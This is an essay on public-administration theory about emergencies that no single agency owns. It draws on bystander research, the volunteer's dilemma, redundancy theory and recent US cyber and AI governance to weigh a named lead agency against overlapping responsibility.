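# Emergencies that no agency owns: past failures, past fixes and the case of AI

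## What it means for an emergency to have no owner

Most governments divide emergencies among agencies, so that one deals with epidemics and another with failing banks. An emergency has no owner when no public body both accepts responsibility for the whole response and has the authority to direct it. An ownership gap is the period when this is the case. Disaster researchers disagree about how often such gaps occur and how much harm they do, and the AI incidents of 2026 have extended this debate to AI.

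An invented case shows how an emergency can have no owner even when every agency does its job. A program that picks its own targets breaks into three networks in the same country. A group of hospitals loses its patient records, a bank can no longer make payments, and the office that pays welfare benefits goes offline. The health regulator sees a patient-safety incident and tells the hospitals to work on paper. The banking regulator sees a payments outage and asks the bank for its recovery plan. The ministry above the benefits office sees a broken computer system and calls the contractor. Each body follows its own plan, under which the event is too small to justify calling for national help. Nobody is responsible for noticing that all three failures come from a single attack that is still spreading.

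### Four senses of being in charge

Being in charge of an emergency can mean four different things. The first is legal authority, the power to give orders that others must obey, such as an order to take a bank's network offline. The second is operational command, which means directing the people who do the work hour by hour. The third is control of money and staff, which determines whether there is anyone to direct. The fourth is answering to the public, which a minister or agency head does afterwards before a legislature or a court.

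These four do not have to belong to the same office. In the invented country, only the interior minister can order a private bank to disconnect. The duty team at the national cyber agency directs the technicians only by giving advice, which they usually take. The technicians work for the hospitals and the bank, and the finance ministry must approve any emergency spending. The prime minister, who has done none of this, will have to answer for the response in parliament next week. Any of these people can truthfully say that the decisive part of the response belongs to somebody else. A lead agency is the body that a government names in advance to direct or coordinate the response to a given kind of emergency, but even it may hold only one of the four.

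Ownership, as defined above, depends on acceptance and authority. A body that has both but lacks money and staff still owns the emergency, though it will probably handle it badly. Its problem is a shortage of capacity, which needs a different remedy from an ownership gap. The two problems are easy to confuse in hindsight, because a slow response looks leaderless whatever the cause.

In one sense, every emergency has an owner, because the president or prime minister ends up with whatever nobody else took. What matters is how long the problem takes to reach that leader and whether the leader accepts it.

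### Four ways ownership fails

- *Underlap*: the matter falls within no body's mandate. No law covers the company whose program is doing the damage, so no regulator has a case to open.
- *Overlap*: the matter falls within several mandates, and each body waits for another or competes with it. The police and the cyber agency can both seize the attacker's servers, and each holds back in the belief that the other is about to move.
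- *No activation*: nobody will declare that the event has crossed the threshold at which emergency plans and powers apply. The interior minister could declare a national emergency at noon, but wants proof that the three outages are connected.
- *Stalled handover*: the problem gets stuck between local, regional and national government. The city has asked the region for technicians, and the national government is waiting for the region to ask in its turn.

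A stalled handover is a constant risk in a pull system, where the higher level of government acts only when the lower level asks. Critics said the handover between Louisiana and Washington stalled in this way after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Distinguishing the four problems matters because they have different remedies. A new statute can fix underlap, but it won't help when a minister already has the power to declare an emergency and is unwilling to use it.

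### What the bystander experiments found

The best-known explanation of why several parties each leave a problem to the others is diffusion of responsibility, an idea from social psychology. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, started with the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which, according to the newspaper account, 38 people had watched from their apartments without calling the police. Darley and Latané suspected that the number of onlookers had kept people from helping, while commentators blamed apathy and city life.

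The experimenters put each student alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone, supposedly for a discussion of the personal problems of college life. They said that the intercom would protect everyone's anonymity and that only one microphone would be live at a time. Every other voice was actually a recording. One recorded speaker mentioned, with some embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. On his second turn he began to stammer, asked for help, choked, and fell silent about two minutes into the turn. The student could not talk to the supposed other listeners or find out what they were doing. The experimenters timed how long the student took to leave the room and tell the assistant in the corridor, and stopped waiting after six minutes. They varied how many other people each student believed were listening.

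| Others the subject believed were listening | Subjects | Reported before the victim fell silent | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every subject who thought nobody else could hear the victim eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who thought four others could hear it. Nobody who had not reported it within three minutes did so later. The groups were small (62% is eight people out of thirteen), but chance alone would rarely produce differences this large.

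Darley and Latané offered three reasons why people might be slower to help when others are present. The duty to help is shared among the group, as is the blame for not helping, and a person who cannot see the others can assume that one of them has already acted. Many of the subjects who did not report the emergency had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané concluded that these subjects were still undecided when the experiment ended, torn between guilt at doing nothing and fear of making fools of themselves by overreacting. Personality tests, including one for a sense of social responsibility, did not predict who would report the emergency.

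A victim heard by more people was about as likely to get help by the end of the fit, but the help came later. If each of $n$ bystanders reports with probability $P$, the chance that at least one does so is $1-(1-P)^n$. With the percentages in the table, this formula gives roughly 85% for one, two or five listeners, because the larger number of listeners offset each one's lower chance of reporting. However, Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the fit, a victim with one listener had about an even chance of having received help, while a victim with five listeners had no chance. This delay is the more worrying result for emergencies that grow by the hour.

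### What later studies changed

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled studies from the 1960s to 2010, with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced an individual's helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The reduction was smaller when the situation looked dangerous or when the bystanders knew one another, and in certain dangerous emergencies there was none. Their explanation is that people recognise dangerous situations as real emergencies faster and more clearly.

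Some later writers put this more strongly. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, a study of the people who watched a Minneapolis police officer kill Floyd in 2020, cites the same meta-analysis for a "reverse bystander effect", in which the presence of others makes a person more likely to step in during violent emergencies. Fischer and colleagues summarize their findings more cautiously, saying that the bystander effect is generally weaker in dangerous situations and absent in some cases.

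*Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, later used security camera footage to study real public conflicts. The researchers started with 1,225 clips from Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster and kept the 219 that showed a conflict clearly enough to code. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and on average nearly four did. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would help by 1.1. (The researchers also note that recent work questions the newspaper story of the 38 witnesses.) A calming gesture counted as help, and the footage came from nightlife and business districts, so the 90.9% is not a universal rate. The result also does not refute Darley and Latané. Philpot and colleagues say they did not test whether a given person is less likely to help in company than alone, and a crowd can include hesitant people and still produce a helper, much as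 the formula above suggests.

Estimates made before the camera studies relied on police files, which, as Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019) points out, leave out conflicts that bystanders settled before the police heard of them. Public inquiries probably have a similar bias, because an emergency that an official took over in the first hour seldom gets one. A collection of inquiry reports will therefore make ownership gaps look more common than they are.

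### Why agencies are not bystanders

None of these experiments or films had agencies as subjects. The students in the seizure experiment had identical roles and no assigned duty, whereas an agency has a mandate and its head can lose a job over it, which keeps some of the pressure to act from diffusing. The students were also free to open the door, while an agency may have no legal power to do the equivalent. Diffusion of responsibility therefore does not explain underlap. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), a formal treatment, defines diffusion as a case in which two agents are responsible at the same time. Its example is a river whose fish die only if two factories both pollute it, so either factory could have saved them by holding back. Overlap resembles this example, but in underlap nobody is in the factories' position.

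The more important difference is that the students had only to find the assistant at the end of the corridor, who then took over. Darley and Latané stressed that reporting an emergency takes no special skill, whereas dealing with it directly often does. This may be why all five subjects who thought that a premedical student with emergency-ward experience was also listening still reported the emergency quickly. A regulator may likewise be quick to send an alert and slow to take command. In the invented attack, there is no assistant to take over, and the alert goes to another body that can also treat it as somebody else's business.

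The measure of success also differs. The invented morning went perfectly by the standard of the camera study, since all three regulators intervened, but the country still lacked a single response. Recent bystander research is more useful here than the famous experiment. Levine (2025), in *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, argues from the camera evidence that in serious emergencies it is harder to make intervention work than to get people to step in, and that making it work depends on the presence and coordination of the group. However, *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* notes how little research there is into whether and how bystanders coordinate. One project listed in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, will use 4,000 clips to look for the causes of collective helping.

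A narrower part of the finding does carry over. In the first hours of an unfamiliar event, agencies can be as isolated from each other as the students were, each knowing that others are involved but unable to see what they are doing. Every agency also depends on individuals, such as the duty officer who wonders at six in the morning whether to wake the minister. It is reasonable to guess that this officer would hesitate as Darley and Latané's students did. That guess concerns delay in overlap and in activation, and evidence from agency cases would have to support it.

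### The problem of many hands

Having no owner is often confused with a related idea in political theory, the "problem of many hands", which Dennis Thompson (1980) named in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson thought the usual responses, which assign responsibility by rank or to the whole collective, distort the notion of responsibility. He argued for judging each person by what they caused and willed.

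Thompson (2017) develops the criteria further in *Designing Responsibility*, where he considers the excuse "If I don't do it, someone else will". The excuse is true more often in an organisation than in private life, because one official can easily replace another. But if it clears one official, it clears all the others too, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an action as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, assuming no other action was sufficient to produce that outcome.

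The many-hands problem is the difficulty of assigning blame after an event that many people contributed to, while an ownership gap is a failure during the emergency itself. Either can occur without the other. If the interior minister took command within the hour and ordered a shutdown that forty officials had helped shape, and it cut off intensive-care monitors, the emergency had an owner but the inquiry would face a many-hands problem. If the minister alone could declare an emergency and delayed the decision for two days, there was an ownership gap, but the inquiry could easily identify who was at fault.

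Darley and Latané listed diffused blame among the reasons people do not act in an emergency. An official who expects an inquiry to name no one has one less reason to act. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observes that when many people contribute to a failure, each is less likely to see their own share of responsibility, and others are less likely to hold them to it. He criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to blame individuals. It described information that was not shared without identifying who had failed to share it, so reformers could not tell which offices to redesign.

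Fear of blame can also delay a warning. The students feared looking foolish, and an official whom everyone would hold responsible for a false alarm has the same motive to wait for proof. Naming one person in advance exposes that person to more blame both for staying silent and for raising a false alarm, and theory alone does not settle which a minister would fear more.

Thompson's remedy is to designate people in advance who must monitor how an organisation is built and see that its defects get fixed. He concedes the irony that this adds more hands. Such an overseer's job would be to find out, a year before the attack on the hospitals, the bank and the benefits office, that each regulator would see only a third of it. The overseer would not command anything during the attack itself.

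## The case for naming one owner in advance

The most direct remedy for an ownership gap is to decide who will own an emergency before it happens. Supporters think that sharing a duty among several bodies encourages each to wait for the others. If the government gives one body the whole duty and the power to direct the rest, that body has nobody to wait for. Armies and fire services have long followed a similar rule, unity of command, under which each responder answers to one superior and the whole response to one commander.

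Naming the owner early also helps a government prepare for the emergency. A team can only rehearse a role that it knows it has. If the cyber agency in the invented attack had held the role, it could have run an exercise the year before and discovered that it had no power to disconnect a private bank. A finance ministry can fund a duty team in one named office, whereas six ministries that share a duty can each cut their part and hope that the others will not. A legislature also knows whom to question afterwards, which gives the person in the post a reason to prepare.

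*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes the funding argument about AI companies and the governments that oversee them. Preparing for failure benefits everybody, but the cost falls on whoever keeps staff and equipment on standby, so everybody prepares too little. Mengesha warns that, without earlier agreement, the critical conversations will take place for the first time during the crisis. Mengesha points out that nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and cyber security all assign the jobs of convening people and raising the alarm in advance. The paper does not propose a single commander, and Mengesha notes that no one actor has authority across all the fields involved.

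Lost time is the hardest loss to recover. If the number of infected networks doubles every three hours, a nine-hour argument about who is in charge leaves eight times as many to clean up.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled the temptation to wait as a simple game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) and linked it to the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané had described. Each of $N$ bodies chooses whether to act or wait without seeing what the others choose. If at least one acts, all receive a benefit $b$, and each one that acts loses a smaller amount $c$. If they all wait, they all get nothing. Each body would prefer that another one act, but would rather act alone than have nobody act.

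Because the bodies are identical, it is natural to look for an equilibrium in which each waits with the same probability $q$ and none could do better by changing its behaviour. Kwak, Lees and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations using Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, derive it for people fleeing a building who might stop to help the injured. The same steps work for agencies:

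1. A body that acts gets $b-c$, whatever the others do.
2. A body that waits gets $b$ unless all the other $N-1$ bodies wait too, which happens with probability $q^{N-1}$. Waiting is therefore worth $b(1-q^{N-1})$ on average.
3. A body will only leave its choice to chance if acting and waiting are worth the same to it. Setting $b-c=b(1-q^{N-1})$ gives $q^{N-1}=c/b$, so $q=(c/b)^{1/(N-1)}$.
4. Nobody acts if all $N$ bodies wait, and the chance of that is $q^N=(c/b)^{N/(N-1)}$.

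The table shows the results when acting costs a fifth of the benefit, so that $c/b=0.2$.

| Bodies | Chance that a given body acts | Nobody acts | Exactly one acts | Two or more act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.0% | 4.0% | 32.0% | 64.0% |
| 6 | 27.5% | 14.5% | 33.0% | 52.5% |
| 20 | 8.1% | 18.4% | 32.5% | 49.1% |

As more bodies are added, the chance that nobody acts rises towards 20%, the ratio of cost to benefit. Exactly one body acts only about a third of the time (last column), and more often several act at once. In the game, each extra body that acts merely wastes another $c$, but in a real emergency two bodies may give contradictory orders. Sharing the duty gains the bodies nothing, because each averages a payoff of $b-c$, which it could have had for certain by always acting.

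The game also has $N$ other equilibria, in each of which one particular body acts and the rest wait. Suppose that everyone expects the cyber agency to act. The others get $b$ by waiting and $b-c$ by joining in, so they wait. The cyber agency gets $b-c$ by acting and nothing by waiting, so it acts. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, remarks that identical players usually cannot reach these equilibria without coordination, because nothing distinguishes the one who should act. Naming an owner tells them who should act. The owner is no worse off than it would be on average under shared duty, and each of the others gains $c$.

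Naming an owner works without any threat of punishment if the owner's cost of acting, $c$, is smaller than its benefit, $b$. A minister who expects ridicule for a false alarm may judge the cost to be larger, and then naming the minister changes nothing. Exercises and a standing budget help by lowering $c$. If the owner also suffers a penalty $d$ when nobody acts, it will act whenever $c$ is smaller than $b+d$. But a penalty for false alarms raises $c$, so a government that punishes both mistakes equally may get no more action than one that punishes neither.

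### How people play the game

People sometimes find an owner without being told. Diekmann gave each of 328 students at the University of Mannheim one version of the game, with a benefit of 100 points that he converted into money. When two players both faced a cost of 50, 39% chose to wait. When one faced a cost of 10 and the other 50, 5% of the low-cost players waited, compared with 81% of the high-cost players. In the equilibrium where everybody randomises, by contrast, the low-cost player waits more often. The results fit better with an idea Diekmann takes from the economist Thomas Schelling, that people settle on whichever solution stands out.

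In a larger group, a small cost advantage did not make one player the obvious choice to act. In groups of five where one player's cost was 40 and everyone else's was 50, 70% of the low-cost players waited for someone else to act, compared with 44% of the others. The players were students who each made a single choice on a questionnaire, with no real partners. If agencies behave similarly, a formal owner adds little when one body is obviously the right one, as a health ministry is for influenza, and adds most when several are about equally suitable.

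The game's best-known prediction, that larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer, has done poorly in laboratory experiments. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but that cases with no volunteer became rarer. They could explain this by adding random variation to players' choices in the model. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) describes the same pattern across the experimental literature: each person does less in a larger group, but experiments typically don't find that the group does worse. Advocates of a named owner therefore should not argue that six agencies are more likely than two to ignore an emergency altogether.

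The argument from delay is stronger, because agencies can usually telephone each other and find out what the others plan to do. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, analyses what happens when players can observe one another. Each must decide how long to wait for somebody else to act, while the delay harms everybody. Even if someone always volunteers eventually, it may be too late.

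Some people volunteer immediately. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, put subjects in groups of two to eight and gave everyone except one unlucky member $10. Anyone could give up $1 in some sessions, or $4 in others, so that the unlucky member ended up with as much as the volunteer, and only the first to offer would pay. Between 15% and 36% of subjects were "let-me-do-it" types, who wanted to be the one who helped and volunteered at the first possible instant. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and the experimenters announced the helper's name to the room. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that enough eager people can overcome the problem of waiting, "unless widespread participation is needed". Large emergencies often need it. An eager regulator can raise the alarm alone, but it cannot also reconnect the bank, restore the hospital records and pay the benefits.

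### Why several regulators can each leave a problem alone

In 2003 the legal scholar William Buzbee gave a different account of neglect, which he called the "regulatory commons". In the traditional tragedy of the commons, herders overgraze a shared pasture because each gains from adding another animal while all of them bear the damage. In Buzbee's version, regulators share an opportunity to regulate but neglect it. This happens when many regulators have potential jurisdiction, none has primacy, and their jurisdictions do not match the causes and effects of the harm.

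The incentives build on each other. People who want something done do not know which regulator to ask, so they complain to different ones. In the invented country, the hospitals would complain to the health regulator and the bank's customers to the banking regulator, and neither would get enough complaints to think the problem urgent. A regulator that did act would get little credit and could not control the other regulators, whose decisions might make its rules ineffective. If it did nothing, the public would be unlikely to blame it, because many others could have acted. It is therefore rational for each regulator to leave the problem alone, even if all agree that it is serious.

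Buzbee writes about legislators and regulators making rules, which takes months or years. He treats crises mainly as the events that finally provoke regulation, which is then intermittent and sometimes strict. His account better explains why no agency has the necessary powers when an emergency starts than why officials fail to use powers they already have.

The volunteer's dilemma assumes that one body's action is enough, but a body acting alone may fail. If it succeeds with probability $s$, acting is worth $sb-c$, where $b$ is the benefit of success and $c$ is the cost of acting. With $c/b=0.2$, even a named owner should do nothing if it expects to succeed less than one time in five. Naming an owner does not raise $s$, but giving it power over the other bodies might.

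### A department that knows the subject, or an office at the centre

Supporters of a named owner disagree about which body it should be. Some want a sectoral lead, meaning the department or agency that deals with the subject in normal times. The United Kingdom has traditionally relied on a lead government department for each kind of emergency. The United States has Sector Risk Management Agencies for critical infrastructure. Mengesha describes these agencies as bringing together the owners and operators in their sector through permanent channels for sharing information.

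The case for a sectoral lead is that it can act most easily, because it already employs the specialists, holds the data and knows which engineer to call at a power company. In Diekmann's lopsided pairs, the player with the lower cost of acting was the one who acted, as the other player expected. A sectoral lead also gets daily practice, because the same people handle small incidents and large ones. And it leaves the cabinet office or the White House free to deal with other matters.

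Those who prefer a central lead, in the office of the president, prime minister or cabinet, point out that large emergencies spread across sectors. A health minister cannot order the finance minister to release money or the education minister to close schools. When two departments disagree, somebody above both has to decide, and it saves time if that person has been following events from the start. A department may also be slow to declare an emergency that its own mistakes helped to cause. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry agreed, criticising the lead government department system as unsuited to emergencies that affect the whole of government.

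The central office has its own weaknesses. It has few staff, most of them generalists, and they must divide their attention among all the country's urgent problems. If the office takes charge of every regional power cut, it will become a bottleneck.

One compromise is to start with the sectoral lead and hand over to the centre once an event passes some threshold. But somebody has to decide when that happens. The department may be reluctant to admit that it needs help, and the centre may be reluctant to take over a problem that could still turn out to be small. This arrangement will be faster than having no plan only if a duty officer can apply the rule for handing over without a meeting.

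Choosing an owner is harder when nobody can tell at first which sector an event belongs to. Mengesha gives the example of a cyber attack that compromises the biological safety procedures of research laboratories, and argues that harms from AI often lack the clear categories of nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. Proposals for a lead agency for AI face the same difficulty.

### What the view needs in order to be right

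Naming an owner helps only if somebody recognises the event as one that owner is responsible for. In the invented attack, the three regulators saw a patient-safety incident, a payments outage and a broken computer system. A law putting the cyber agency in charge of cyber emergencies would not have alerted the agency, because nobody had identified the attack as a cyber emergency.

A named owner can make things worse here, because the other bodies then have a good reason to stand back. Suppose that six bodies would all notice an event if it had no owner, but that once one of them is the owner, the other five leave everything to it. In the game, six bodies sharing the duty all wait 14.5% of the time. An owner that missed more than about one event in seven would therefore leave more emergencies unattended than the six did without an owner. Real groups seem to do better than the game predicts,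 so the owner probably has to be even more reliable than that to improve on them.

The owner also needs power over the other agencies, which may come from a statute, control of the money or the known backing of the head of government. Without that power, naming an owner only identifies whom to blame. This problem is more serious for a sectoral lead than for a central one, because a sectoral lead has to direct departments of equal rank.

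Supporters of the view could easily use these conditions to excuse every failure by a named owner, blaming poor recognition or too little power, and then no case could count against the view. A fair test has to check the laws and plans in force beforehand to see whether the owner had enough power, and the records of the first days to see whether its officials knew what they were dealing with. If an owner that met both conditions still took as long to act as a group of bodies with no leader, that would be evidence against the view, and several such cases would be strong evidence. So would a set of emergencies in which bodies without a named owner produced a single plan as quickly as bodies with one.

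The measure that matters is the time from the first credible warning to the first decision that binds everyone involved. But governments that appoint an owner often give it more money and staff at the same time, so a faster response afterward may be due to the added resources. The most informative cases are those in which a government changed who was in charge without changing the budget, or raised the budget without changing who was in charge.

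## The case for overlapping responsibility, and the case that capacity matters more

Some scholars of public administration believe a government is safer when several bodies can deal with the same emergency than when only one is responsible, because one may succeed where another fails. Others think the number of bodies matters much less than whether any of them has the staff, information and willingness to act.

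### Landau's argument for duplication

The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication, which governments usually treat as waste, in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. In engineering, redundancy means having more than one way of doing a task, so the task fails only if all of them fail. Landau borrowed a result from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown that unreliable parts can make up a system more reliable than any of them. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on a blog about military purchasing, quotes the step that mattered most to Landau, that reliability grows geometrically while the number of spare parts grows only arithmetically. Each spare adds about the same cost but multiplies the chance of failure by a fraction.

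Jonathan Bendor, another political scientist, developed the argument as it applies to government agencies in *Parallel Systems* (1985). Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his illustration of a car with two separate brake circuits, either of which can stop it. If each circuit fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred, and a third circuit cuts the risk to one in a thousand. These figures hold only if a fault in one circuit does not affect the others.

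Landau also argued that overlap helps officials detect mistakes. Officials who adopt a single plan in an unfamiliar situation are running an experiment without a control, so they cannot tell whether a different plan would have worked better. In passages reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he recommends trying several competing strategies separately and at the same time, and warns that an organisation with the bare minimum of parts could not detect error. The blog gives the example of rocket launches, for which the Pentagon was paying more than $400 million each on average. It says nobody would have known that a launch could cost under $100 million if SpaceX had not built a rival rocket. In an emergency, a second agency's estimate of how many networks are infected can show within hours that the first agency's estimate may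 be wrong.

Landau argued against an older tradition. According to *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability*, Herman Finer (1941) considered clear lines of command and control the basis of ministerial responsibility in a democracy. Finer's concern still applies, because overlap adds to the problem of many hands.

### Three agencies and one blind spot

Suppose that each of three bodies catches 60% of emergencies in time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss the same emergency is $0.4^3=0.064$, or 6.4%, whereas one body alone would miss 40%. Suppose instead that in 20% of emergencies a shared cause makes all three miss the emergency. In the remaining 80% their chances are as before, so the overall chance that all three miss is $0.2+0.8\times0.064=0.251$, or about 25%.

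| Bodies watching | All miss it, if their mistakes are unrelated | All miss it, if a shared cause blinds everyone 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 52% |
| 2 | 16% | 33% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 25% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 20.3% |

Adding bodies can never bring the figure in the last column below 20%. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, gives the general rule that no amount of redundancy can make total failure less likely than the common cause. Making the bodies more different from one another is therefore often better than adding more of them. In the example, going from three bodies to six lowers the risk by about five percentage points, while halving the shared blind spot lowers it by more than nine.

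Agencies share blind spots when they rely on the same briefings, buy the same monitoring software or make the same assumptions about what an attack looks like. This is a particular risk with AI. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that most technical expertise in advanced AI sits in a handful of companies and that the government is trying to catch up. If three agencies all rely on a developer to tell them when its model is behaving dangerously, all three will miss the problem if the developer does.

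The arithmetic also assumes that one success is enough. That is true of noticing an emergency, because one body can alert the rest, but a response often needs several bodies to succeed together. If reconnecting the bank, restoring the hospital records and paying the benefits each have an independent 60% chance of success, all three happen only 21.6% of the time. Acquisition Talk gives the example of a production line with a hundred steps, each 99% reliable, which completes them all only 36.6% of the time.

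The invented country therefore had three regulators but no redundancy, because each watched its own sector and could not have done another's job. Landau's argument supports adding a second body able to see all three outages, but not splitting the work among more sector regulators.

Duplication is also compatible with having one person in charge. A commenter on the Acquisition Talk post disputed its claim that the Pentagon's planning system, introduced under Robert McNamara, discourages redundancy. The commenter wrote that the same system gave the United States the nuclear triad of bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, a very expensive form of redundancy. Yet only the president can order the use of any of the three. Someone who favors a named owner can accept this arrangement, in which several bodies watch and can act but one directs them.

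### Ostrom and the police

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom offered a different defence of having many bodies. She studied polycentric governance, in which many centres of decision are formally independent but take each other into account. In the 1970s, reformers in the United States wanted to merge the many small police forces of metropolitan areas into a few large ones. Ostrom (2010), in *Beyond Markets and States*, recalls that she and her colleagues found the theory behind these proposals to be wrong. Areas with a mix of large and small forces could gain from scale in some services and avoid its disadvantages in others. For example, a crime laboratory may be cheaper per case when it serves a million people, while a patrol may work better when the officers know the streets.

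Each of these police forces did the work that suited its size, so they were not spares for each other in Landau's sense. Ostrom claims that a system with no single head can still be orderly. She also reports experiments in which people shared a resource that they could ruin by taking too much. Communication alone reduced overuse and raised everybody's earnings, although game theory predicted that it would make no difference, because nobody could enforce a promise. Large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and of forests around the world gave further reason to doubt that governments always manage such resources better than the people who use them.

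This evidence is a weaker guide to emergencies. Farmers who share a canal deal with each other for years and can punish a cheat next season, whereas agencies facing a new kind of attack may have only hours to respond and may never have worked together. Polycentric arrangements seem most likely to help in an emergency if the bodies involved have already built working relationships by handling smaller incidents together.

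### How an extra agency can make things worse

Unlike brake circuits, agencies can change their behaviour in response to each other. Earlier models of redundancy treated each agency's behaviour as fixed. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, instead let agencies choose how much effort to make and which policy to pursue, while a political superior chose how many agencies to put on the task. He found that several agencies can be less effective than one because each can leave the work to the others, the same collective action problem as in the volunteer's dilemma. *Redundancy and Reliability* also shows that free-riding can make a system with more redundancy less reliable.

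Free-riding would have to be severe to cancel the benefit of overlap. In the worked example, a lone body misses 40% of emergencies. Three bodies that slack off equally miss more than that only if each one's catch rate falls from 60% to below about 26%, because $0.74^3$ is roughly 0.4. Free-riding is far more likely to make the second and third bodies poor value for money than to make three bodies worse than one.

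Some of Ting's results favor redundancy, which can help a political superior whose agencies have different goals from hers. It helps less if even one agency largely shares her goals, and she may not need it at all if she can take the task away from an agency that disappoints her. The threat of losing the task probably works better on an agency writing rules over two years than on one with six hours to act.

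Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security at Stanford, wrote *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* after the attacks of September 2001, when the United States was hurrying to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. He argued that more guards might produce less security. One reason was the shirking that Ting modeled. Another was that an extra component can itself cause a failure that destroys all the others. Sagan's example, which Farnam Street reprints, is an aircraft on which 40% of engine failures, such as fires, also disable every other engine. Suppose that each engine fails on one flight in ten, which is unrealistically often, and that the plane can fly on any one engine. A plane with one engine then crashes on 10% of flights, and a second engine lowers that to 8.2%. A third engine raises it to 11.5% and a fourth to 15.1%. Sagan notes that Boeing used an analysis of this kind when it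 put two engines on the 777. An extra agency can do similar damage if it has the power to disconnect networks and uses it on a hospital that another agency has just restored.

Sagan also thought that a backup encourages people to take more risks. The joint that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, had two rubber seals, called O-rings, with the second there in case the first leaked. Acquisition Talk nevertheless uses Challenger as an example of a system where a single part could destroy everything. On the night before the launch, four senior managers at Thiokol, which made the rocket booster, at first supported a delay because of the cold, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second O-ring. The cold had weakened both seals. Others explain the decision by pressure to launch on time or by a culture that had gradually come to accept more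 risk, so the case does not prove Sagan's point, but it does illustrate how a shared cause of failure and faith in a backup can work together. An agency that knows two others are watching may be similarly relaxed about an odd report.

### Letting the best-placed agency lead

Some officials favour a looser arrangement for practical reasons. The United States assigns a lead agency to each of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, leads for eight of them. On 17 March 2026, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told an audience in Washington that agencies should not follow these assignments too strictly. "I don't necessarily need to be in charge all the time," he said. CyberScoop's *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up* reported that he thought it mattered more which agency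 had the best relationship with the company that needed help. That might be CISA for some infrastructure owners, and the Department of Energy, the FBI or the National Security Agency for others.

Andersen wanted to avoid another "Guam situation". In 2023 Microsoft blamed a Chinese hacking group, Volt Typhoon, for attacks on critical infrastructure in Guam, a Pacific island with large American military bases. Andersen recalled that over the next couple of years everybody raced to the island "like kids chasing a soccer ball". He did not name the agencies, but the Air National Guard reported that Indo-Pacific Command, Cyber Command, the National Guard Bureau, the FBI, CISA and the Department of Homeland Security all sent people to a cyber summit there in November 2023, as did utilities and commercial providers. MeriTalk, which covered the same speech in March, summarised the past missteps as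 having created confusion and limited impact.

The trouble in Guam, then, was too many volunteers. This is common in the volunteer's dilemma, where two or more bodies often act at once. When people say that nobody was in charge, they usually mean there were too few. Both problems can occur in the same emergency, as in Guam, where six agencies were on the island and none was responsible for the plan.

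Andersen still wanted one agency to lead each engagement, but he wanted it chosen for its relationships instead of its place on a list. This keeps the main advantage of a named owner if the agencies agree quickly on who is best placed. In an unfamiliar emergency they may not, and a fixed list is useful then because nobody needs to discuss it. A workable compromise would be to keep the list as the default and let the lead agency pass the job on. The advice also suited CISA, which had too much to do. The chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee had already questioned how CISA handled its role as lead for telecommunications after another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, broke into that sector, and by early 2026 CISA had lost about a third of its staff, as CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* reported.

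Overlap also protects against an owner who does not want the job. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that AI laws that rely on the cooperation of the president's administration are brittle, and prefers distributed and independent oversight. Its example is President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in his first week. But overlap can also cause delay, as it did in Washington in 2026. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described a "knife fight" in which the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and factions friendly to industry stalled federal AI policy, weeks after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials with its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Both cases concern policy made over months, and they suggest that overlap helps keep a subject alive when one body drops it but is a poor way to settle what to do about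 it.

### The case that capacity matters more

For those who stress capacity, the argument over one owner or several is mostly about formal structure. Without specialists, neither a single owner nor three overlapping agencies can judge a warning. An owner who has specialists but is afraid to act will delay by asking them for another report.

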